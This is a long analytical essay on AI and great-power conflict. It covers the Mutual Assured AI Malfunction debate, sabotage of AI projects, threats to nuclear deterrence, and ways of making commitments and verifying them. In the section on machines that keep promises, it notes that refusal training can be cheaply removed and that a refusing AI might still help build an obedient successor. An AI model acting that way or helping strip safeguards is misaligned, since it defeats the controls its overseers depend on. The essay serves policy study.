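A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to damage the project instead of starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that great powers would do this, and named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state does not try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals' options range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and a state would normally start with the mildest.

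Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it. They propose that governments make this standoff safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, discussing how they would respond, and letting each other verify what their data centres are being used for.

Delaney divides the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack, and gives a personal estimate for each:

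| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that MAIM works as its authors predict. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. Delaney's 17% looks much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, but it measures something different because it includes cyberattacks. States already carry out cyberattacks against each other, and many would not lead to war. The 25% is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, falling to 15% if each is ten percentage points lower and rising to 39% if each is ten points higher.

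### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a government knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but that an AI project has no such line. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), proposes drawing one at "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs design the next generation of AI without human help.

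In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this line would come dangerously late, because he thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce a decisive lead. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI's abilities tend to improve together. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will probably get better at AI research too, and developers can't reliably predict by how much.

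Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has tested that threshold by taking down its power grid.

Vague threats can deter, but those threats concern an event that everyone would notice. Small advances in AI are a more serious problem, and they are already happening. METR estimates that AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic by roughly 70% by October 2026. That is well short of full automation, but it is hard to say at what percentage China should feel entitled to attack, or how it would know that the company had reached that level.

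Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because states would threaten sabotage to make their rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr summarises their critique, intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

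Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to critics who write as if the race would otherwise be calm. It is a less convincing defence of announcing a doctrine of sabotage, because a government that has publicly promised to attack at some point will find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report.

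### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt because they depend on fragile supply chains and on data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually cause only a delay. Developers track a model's training closely, can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong, and can spread the work over many sites. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept making progress. Such exercises depend heavily on their designers' assumptions, and he acknowledges his sample is small.

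A delay could still matter a great deal. Defeated industrial powers usually recovered, so setting one back by a year achieved little. But if the first country to build superintelligence gained a permanent advantage, a one-year delay could decide which country that was. A delay would help only a state close enough behind to overtake the leader in that time. China might be able to, but Russia could not, so it would have to keep attacking indefinitely.

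Rehman and his colleagues raise a separate objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 30, and sabotage ruins it with probability s. The state will go ahead if

100(1 − s) > 30

and the threat therefore deters it only if s is above 70%. If the prize is worth 1,000, s has to be above 97%. The more powerful leaders think superintelligence is, the harder it is to deter them by threatening the project alone. As Abecassis points out, the deterring state may then have to threaten other targets as well, which is much more dangerous.

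Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would push states towards safer methods even if it could not make them stop. Suppose the state in the example could also use a slower method that costs the same, yields 60% of the prize and would not be attacked. It will then avoid the risky method if s is above 40%, however large the prize. This is a much better argument, but it works only if rivals can tell the two methods apart and the slower one doesn't lead to superintelligence soon afterwards, and Abecassis doubts both.

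### The risk of a wider war

Mazarr thinks the threat of physical attack is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also objects to comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

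Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which do not depend on retaliation. They also argue that sabotage would be self-defence, since the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. Other governments might come to accept this, but it would not stop the target from retaliating. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed it, so the better precedents are the three Cold War cases in which a great power considered such an attack on another. Each time it held back, even though the target could retaliate only weakly or not at all.

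Low-level sabotage seems much more likely than missile strikes because it carries less risk and the target may not know who was responsible. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that advanced projects could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their own security. If this made the projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be very unstable.

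### Long uncertainty or sudden change

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps thinks a faster race might be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty before AGI. Kreps adds that states have ways to manage this uncertainty, and that AGI might reduce it by improving their predictions. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027, leaving little time for careful regulation. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

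Their disagreement resembles the older one about slow and fast overtakings. A ten-year period of uncertainty with a 1% chance of war each year would carry a total risk of about 10%. A two-year race would be equally dangerous if its yearly risk were 4.9%. Kreps's advice is therefore sound only if speeding up the race multiplies the yearly risk by less than five.

The two also describe different causes of war. Long uncertainty lets both sides overestimate their present strength, while a sudden change makes one side fear the future. Rendall and colleagues think AI could bring both dangers at once. A state might enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems, and AI would leave leaders less time to find out.

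The risk of preventive attack may be highest if AI improves at an intermediate speed. Delaney points out that if AI improves very fast, China may not notice in time to respond, and if it improves slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. A transition lasting months or a few years would be fast enough to frighten a rival while still leaving it time to act. Mazarr expects more gradual change, with many small advances arriving at different times in different fields and often taking years to become useful. If he is right, there would be no single moment when an attack looked necessary.

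### Which conditions AI meets

AI meets some of the conditions for preventive war much better than others:

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader cannot make a binding promise to use its advantage mildly | Met, if the advantage becomes decisive |
| Leaders expect a large, fast and lasting shift | Possible, but neither government clearly expects one |
| The weaker side can see the shift in time | Partly met, because data centres are visible but secret models are not |
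| An attack would work | Doubtful, unless a short delay is enough |
| An attack would cost less than it saves | Not met for open attacks on a nuclear power, possibly met for covert sabotage |

The commitment problem is more severe than in most earlier power shifts. A state that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. Delaney sees some hope because the United States might not want to overthrow the Chinese government even if it could. Doing so would divert resources from a booming economy and end profitable trade, and a few surviving Chinese nuclear weapons could still destroy American cities. But Chinese leaders would be relying on an American calculation that could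 change.

The damage a war would do is the main reason to expect restraint. For China to gain from open war, the American lead would have to threaten it with damage close to that of a nuclear war, and China would have to be nearly certain of this in advance. Leaders who believed the worst forecasts might judge that both conditions were met, but a government that only thought those forecasts plausible would have good reason to wait, spy and copy.

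### Taiwan and smaller wars

A state might find it less dangerous to attack a rival's AI outside the rival's territory. Taiwan is the most important possible target, because the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in factories on the island. American companies design the leading AI chips but depend on TSMC to make them. China has less access to these chips because of American export controls, so a blockade that stopped production might hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.

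A rough calculation shows how much China could gain if America lost access to Taiwan's chips. Suppose China has a fifth of America's computing power, as the 2025 estimate of AI supercomputers implies. If America's total doubled every year and China's grew by 50% a year, China would have only about 8% as much as America after three years. If losing Taiwan's chips cut American growth to 20% a year and China's growth didn't change, China would have about 39% after three years. China would still be behind, because American companies would keep the chips they already had, but it would be catching up.

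The assumption that China's growth would not change is optimistic, because a war could bring sanctions and cut China off from foreign equipment that its chip factories need. China has reasons for wanting Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, and a desire to slow American AI would probably not be enough by itself to start a war, but it could affect the timing. Chinese leaders already considering an attack might act before AI strengthened American forces, or before the United States had built enough chip factories at home to need Taiwan less.

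A government can also hit an American company's data centres without striking the United States itself. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. These attacks were not preventive, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an American lead in AI.

States with weak AI industries may be the most willing to take such risks. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason than China to sabotage foreign projects because Russia has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might even prefer preventive war if it couldn't disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models.

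A small war could also remove some of the restraint against a direct attack. Delaney notes that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan. China would then be weighing the risks of widening a war rather than starting one.

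## Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

The prospect of nuclear retaliation is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would openly attack the other to stop its AI development. If AI could remove that prospect, the country leading in AI might be able to conquer a nuclear rival, and the rival would have reason to act before its weapons became useless. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore consider the survival of deterrence more important than which country builds AGI first. If deterrence holds, they expect the loser of the race to keep its own territory safe, though it might lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad.

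An attacker could try to find and destroy its rival's hidden weapons, disrupt the command systems used to launch them, or build missile defences good enough to stop any that survived. It could also combine these approaches, since with better defences a first strike would need to destroy fewer weapons.

### What accuracy and sensors had already changed

Nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy before the recent advances in AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that hardening weapons, hiding them and having many gave less protection than before. They summarise their research in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. The table shows the effect on an arsenal of 200 silos.

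| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left on average, 1985 accuracy | Silos left on average, 2017 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

Nuclear forces have also become harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Even during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, so there are fewer targets to hit.

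Lieber and Press expected the strongest countries to keep secure nuclear forces and weaker ones to struggle to do so, but they did not conclude that deterrence was over. Their evidence is better on silos than on submarines and truck-mounted missiles, because they quantify missile accuracy but describe only a trend in sensing.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours that November, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment examined how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. AI could help find submarines by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals and picking out faint patterns that human analysts miss. But seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an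 attacker that missed even one would fail.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at spotting trucks in satellite images. The defender can respond cheaply with netting, tunnels and decoys, or by driving faster. If a satellite spots a launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. With a ten-minute flight, the area is about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple either area. An attacker that could track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight would avoid this problem, but it would have to do so for every launcher at once.

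The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data will not make such a strike reliable. Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, that some of the data will be wrong or planted by the enemy, and analysts can't tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. Extra sensor readings help to rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but the computing needed to combine them may grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer could come too late, after the launchers have moved.

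Lin points out that this computing limit applies to the hardest cases, and that computers can often find a nearly optimal answer much more quickly. A nearly optimal answer is less useful against nuclear forces than in a conventional battle, because an attacker that finds 98 of 100 launchers could still suffer catastrophic retaliation from the other two. On the other hand, results about which problems are too hard for computers often depend on unproved assumptions, some of which have turned out to be false.

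Geist's point about deception seems stronger. The defender knows its own forces and can test its decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess. AI can also help the defender deceive the attacker by generating false signals and images. Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines".

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

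0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

so there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. The table gives the chance of at least one survivor for other cases.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | 10 warheads | 100 warheads | 500 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. If the chance for each were 99%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one survived. Missile defences that stopped 90% of the surviving warheads would reduce the chance that at least one got through to about 10%.

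These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. If the 100 warheads were on ten submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each, the chance that any warheads survived would be about 10% instead of 63%. But each surviving submarine would carry ten warheads, so the average number of surviving warheads would still be one. In the extreme case, where all the warheads survive or are destroyed together, the attack has a 99% chance of destroying all of them and a 1% chance of destroying none.

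Correlated failures can therefore make a perfect strike much more likely than it is in the simple calculation. They also make the attacker's confidence depend on a few judgements, such as whether its cyberattack will work and whether decoys have fooled its sensors. If the attacker is wrong about either, many of the targeted weapons could survive, and it can't discover the mistake by testing weapons one at a time.

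In the earlier example of a nuclear crisis, a state defending a prize worth 50 units should accept at most a 4.8% risk of a war that would do it 1,000 units of damage. If a first strike reduced the possible damage to 200 units, the limit would rise to 20%. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that specialists disagree about whether such reductions matter. Most academics think that retaliation with even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be devastating enough to deter an attack. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Anyone who accepts that view should expect AI to affect deterrence well before a perfect strike becomes possible.

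### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

James Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues makes the fullest argument that AI will not end deterrence. He doesn't think anyone can usefully define superintelligence, so he asks what it could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, and it could not predict a line of attack that a general chose by tossing coins in private before the order went out. It also could not forecast the exact results of complex events, because too much of the necessary information is out of reach.

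A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps. Sensors, missiles and people all have to work as planned against submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. No country can rehearse this against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could even estimate the chance of success reliably. The delay between inventing a weapon and fielding it would also usually give the other side time to respond.

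Attacks on command systems face similar limits. Fearon thinks that disabling communications would usually have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, and the hardest to assess. But intruders can't safely test their software on the real network, because the target may take the test for the start of a war. A state may retaliate even if its leaders are dead. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain the prime minister's instructions for that situation.

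Near-perfect missile defence looks harder still. A defence against missiles from Russia or China would have less than 30 minutes to identify and hit targets moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, many of which could be decoys. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared its rival's missile defence would work could use undersea drones or smuggle weapons into the rival's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

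Fearon uses North Korea to show how little an economic lead might achieve if deterrence holds. North Korea has about 7% of America's population, and by Winter-Levy's figure the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times its economic strength. Yet Fearon judges that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and it has kept them despite American superiority. If a thousandfold advantage can't overcome North Korea's deterrent, an AI boom that made the American economy several times larger than China's would not let the United States conquer China.

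North Korea is an imperfect example because the United States also did not invade it in the decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. North Korean artillery already threatened Seoul during that time. Lieber and Press would also expect an arsenal like North Korea's to be hard to protect. The example supports Fearon's claim about wealth better than it supports a claim that small arsenals will stay secure.

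### Can anyone set limits in advance?

The obvious objection to Fearon is that people can't know what an AI far more intelligent than they are might invent. Finding every submarine, unlike travelling faster than light, wouldn't violate the laws of physics. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of officers or leaders. He replies that if we assume AI could do anything physics allows, the threats are endless and we can't protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all advanced AI work immediately, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

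This is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that AI will have unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that AI will lack them. Fearon's argument is strongest for AI that improves on today's sensors and weapons. A president would still need to be confident that even a much better system had found every weapon, and its past successes would not prove that it had identified every decoy.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a more specific case against Fearon's view. He argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, mostly by automating engineering and administration. A country with a large AI lead could then afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. In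 his example, the defence loses the spending race if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but wins if the interceptor costs $100,000.

Decoys could make defence more expensive than attack again. If each missile released ten decoys that the defender couldn't distinguish from the warhead, the defender would need 11 interceptors, costing $1.1 million, to stop one $1 million missile. Pimpale's conclusion therefore depends on both cheap production and AI getting much better at telling warheads from decoys. His forecast also assumes that most of the cost of military hardware is work that AI can do, although materials, testing and physical labour would still have to be paid for.

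The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast the threatened state can adapt. If the advantage develops faster than the state can adapt, the state is temporarily vulnerable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries usually take a very long time to modify their strategic weapons. A country would see a rival deploy thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but it might not notice that the rival had learned to find its launchers in data the rival already collected. A hidden advance in analysis could therefore leave the country less time to respond than a much larger building programme would.

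### The danger of feeling vulnerable

A state may take risks to protect its weapons even if they are safe. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's forces could undermine deterrence. A worried state could sabotage the rival's AI, but it could also change its own nuclear forces.

The simplest way to preserve deterrence is to build more weapons. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, expanding the arsenal from 100 to 500 warheads raises the average number that survive from one to five. But the rival may see the larger arsenal as preparation for an attack and expand its own.

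A state could also adopt launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an attack but before any weapon lands. This protects silos from a first strike but leaves little time to discover a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a May 2026 article, warns that officers who trust an AI system too much may be less likely to question it as Petrov did.

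If leaders fear that an attack could kill them or cut their communications, they may let lower-level commanders decide whether to launch. If one leader had a 0.1% chance each year of ordering a launch by mistake, the risk over 20 years would be about 2%. If ten commanders could each launch independently, with the same yearly chance of error, it would be about 18%. Delegation could still look worthwhile to a government that expected a rival to destroy its command system, but if that expectation were wrong, the government would have accepted the extra danger unnecessarily.

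Automatic retaliation would go further. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who think the United States may need an AI-based automated response system because faster weapons leave less time to react. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to a Modern War Institute article. The United States and China have both committed to human control over nuclear decisions. The May 2026 article expects states confident in their second-strike forces to be less willing to automate in dangerous ways, so states with small or vulnerable arsenals should be the most tempted.

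Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one look more promising. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Launch on warning and delegated launch authority would make such a crisis more dangerous, and governments could adopt both long before AI could find a submarine.

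## Ways to make a rapid AI shift less dangerous

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many ways to keep an AI lead from ending in war. Some would make the leader's promises easier to believe. Others would reveal hidden progress, slow the race, or make an attack less rewarding. All of them are harder to make work if the leader grows strong enough to break its promises without consequences.

### Promising not to use a lead

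Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The promise is narrow, because the United States could still build the best AI and outgrow everyone else. Patell and Guest argue that making it is in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do the country great harm even if it won.

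The promise has to hold when the United States is far stronger than it is now, and under leaders who may want different things. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that might make it believable:

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example | Could it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Only if the loss outweighs the gains from domination |
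| Reducible | At the start, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Same condition, but more promising |
| Sunk | At the start, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of good faith because the government that rivals should fear is the one more willing to bear them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 30 in a preventive war. If the United States has to spend 50 to show good faith, the aggressive government will do so because it still gains 50. The restrained one would rather risk the war, in which it would lose only 30.

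A large enough penalty for breaking the promise avoids this problem. If the penalty is 120, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word, but if it is 80, the government will wait until it is strong enough and then break the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a rival, and a country that dominates the world needs others' trust less.

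They find escrow more promising. In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and keeps or destroys it if the United States breaks its promise. The United States could, for example, put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. But collateral that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also take the chips back by force. Other enemies could also attack chips held abroad, as Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

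No stake that a government would plausibly hand over is worth as much as ruling the world, so escrow can't solve the extreme case. But a promise may help even if nobody fully believes it. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should attack only if

chance of being trampled > cost of war / cost of being trampled

If a country's leaders think war is half as bad as being trampled by a rival, war seems justified to them only when the chance of being trampled is above 50%. For China, that chance depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to trample others. If Chinese leaders gave each of these an 80% chance, the combined chance would be 51%, just enough to justify war. If American pledges lowered only the last figure to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 38%. Nuclear weapons raise the threshold further by making war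 nearly as bad as defeat.

Patell and Guest propose modest measures that they think the United States could start soon, including regular talks, more say for Congress over first strikes, and less secrecy towards Congress about weapons designed with AI's help. They expect no single measure to be enough. New rules for AI weapons could even alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons are close.

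### Machines that would keep the promise

AI might help states make binding commitments. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the ability to make credible commitments among the things AI may change. For instance, developers could train American AI to refuse any order that would violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and mechanisms that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first.

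The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. But it punished a weaker state that couldn't stop it, whereas a mechanism to restrain the leader in AI would have to withstand attempts by the leader's own engineers to bypass it.

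The technical obstacles are also serious. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train the refusals away. An AI that refuses to attack might still help invent a weapon or build a successor that obeys. Making its rules permanent would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct a bad rule. Simple limits look more practical. A missile that shuts down over a rival's territory only has to detect its location, while an active shield would have to determine who started the war. Such guarantees would reassure a rival completely if they worked, but they are the furthest from being ready.

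### Checking what a rival is building

Verification addresses a different cause of war, the fear that a rival is hiding its progress. Most proposals start with computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent verification methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology.

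Drawing on that work, Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help trample it, and that there are no dangerous systems it doesn't know about. Counting chips helps mainly with the second, and even small gaps in the count matter. If a country has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them, the missing 500,000 could supply five secret projects of 100,000 chips each. Even a perfect count would not reveal a better training method or what a government plans to do with a finished model.

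Inspections can also expose the country that allows them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in a 2023 article that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology runs through the whole economy. Inspectors then need to see a great deal, including much that is valuable for reasons unrelated to arms control. AI fits this description closely, since the same chips can train a tutoring program or a cyberweapon. If states also threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, they could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets.

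Cold War agreements limited missile submarines, which each superpower could count by satellite during construction and in port without learning where they were on patrol. A monitoring device that reported only whether someone had broken a rule might similarly let countries check compliance with an AI agreement without exposing other secrets, though both sides would have to trust the device.

Verification can warn the weaker side that the leading side is breaking an agreement, though it can't prevent the breach. Expelling the inspectors would itself be a warning. A warning is useful only if it comes while the weaker side can still respond.

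### Agreeing to slow down

In the earlier model of preventive war, spreading the same power shift over two steps made a peaceful deal possible. Two countries might agree to slow AI development for that reason or to make AI safer, but each would be tempted to cheat.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when such an agreement could hold. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either chooses the faster pace, both suffer a cost, c, which stands for accidents, misuse or conflict. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Neither gains by breaking an agreement to hold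 back if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, before counting the danger. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, which makes the left side 18. The table gives the average payoffs for two levels of danger.

| What the countries do | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for the racer, 42 for the other | 58 for the racer, 22 for the other |
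| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

With c at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. With c at 30, they face a trust dilemma like the earlier one, and a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do so. With c at 60, 30% would be enough. In this model, greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, but a country always needs some trust that its rival will hold back too.

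That result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger. If a second racer added more than 18 to the loss, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries race permanently once either breaks the agreement. Suppose c is 10, and in each round without AGI the countries earn 5 each if both hold back and 4 each if both race, while a country that races while the other holds back earns 7. Cooperation can then last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 53%. The threat of a future race can hold an agreement together while AGI is distant, but as AGI gets close the threat weakens and the temptation to cheat grows, just when cheating matters most.

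Root is less hopeful about repeated play. In Root's basic game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game, adding "wonder weapons" and allowing preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. The two RAND studies reach different conclusions about repetition, but in both, shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

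An agreement to slow down would also need enforcement. Suppose one side secretly works at four times the agreed pace. If the other finds out after three months and then matches that pace, it will trail by a little over two months. If detection takes a year, it will trail by nine months. A gap that long could be decisive if AI was by then speeding up its own development. A limit on computing power would also have to tighten over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a project that needs eight times the limit today would fit under it in three years.

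Sharing the benefits would reduce the temptation to race. In the example, if the runner-up could expect 70 instead of 40, the gain from racing alone would fall from 18 to 9, and even the smaller danger would be enough to support cooperation. Abraham and colleagues note that earlier writers recommended real-time access to the most advanced models as part of an international agreement.

A leader could break a promise to share after winning, just as it could break a promise not to dominate. It can cut off remote access overnight, but it can't take back a model that its rival has already copied or chips on its rival's territory, so handing over such benefits early is more convincing than promising them for later. Doing so also narrows the leader's lead and may spread dangerous abilities. American limits on chip exports and model copying work against this kind of sharing.

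### Surviving the shift

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, however quickly AGI arrives, rather than on winning or slowing the race. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, and its rivals gain less by attacking it.

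Mazarr combines a similar programme with mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and building spare capacity. An attacker able to disable ten equal sites would stop half the work of a country with 20 sites but only 5% of the work of a country with 200.

Resilience works even if the other side breaks its promises, but it does less for the commitment problem if only the leader becomes resilient. China would then find it harder to disrupt an American project but would feel no safer from what the project might produce. To have less reason to attack, China would need confidence in its own defences and nuclear forces. Resilience can also conflict with verification, because inspectors will struggle to count chips that a government has hidden and dispersed.

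### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had held the first meeting of that round by 24 September.

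During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the United States and China agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

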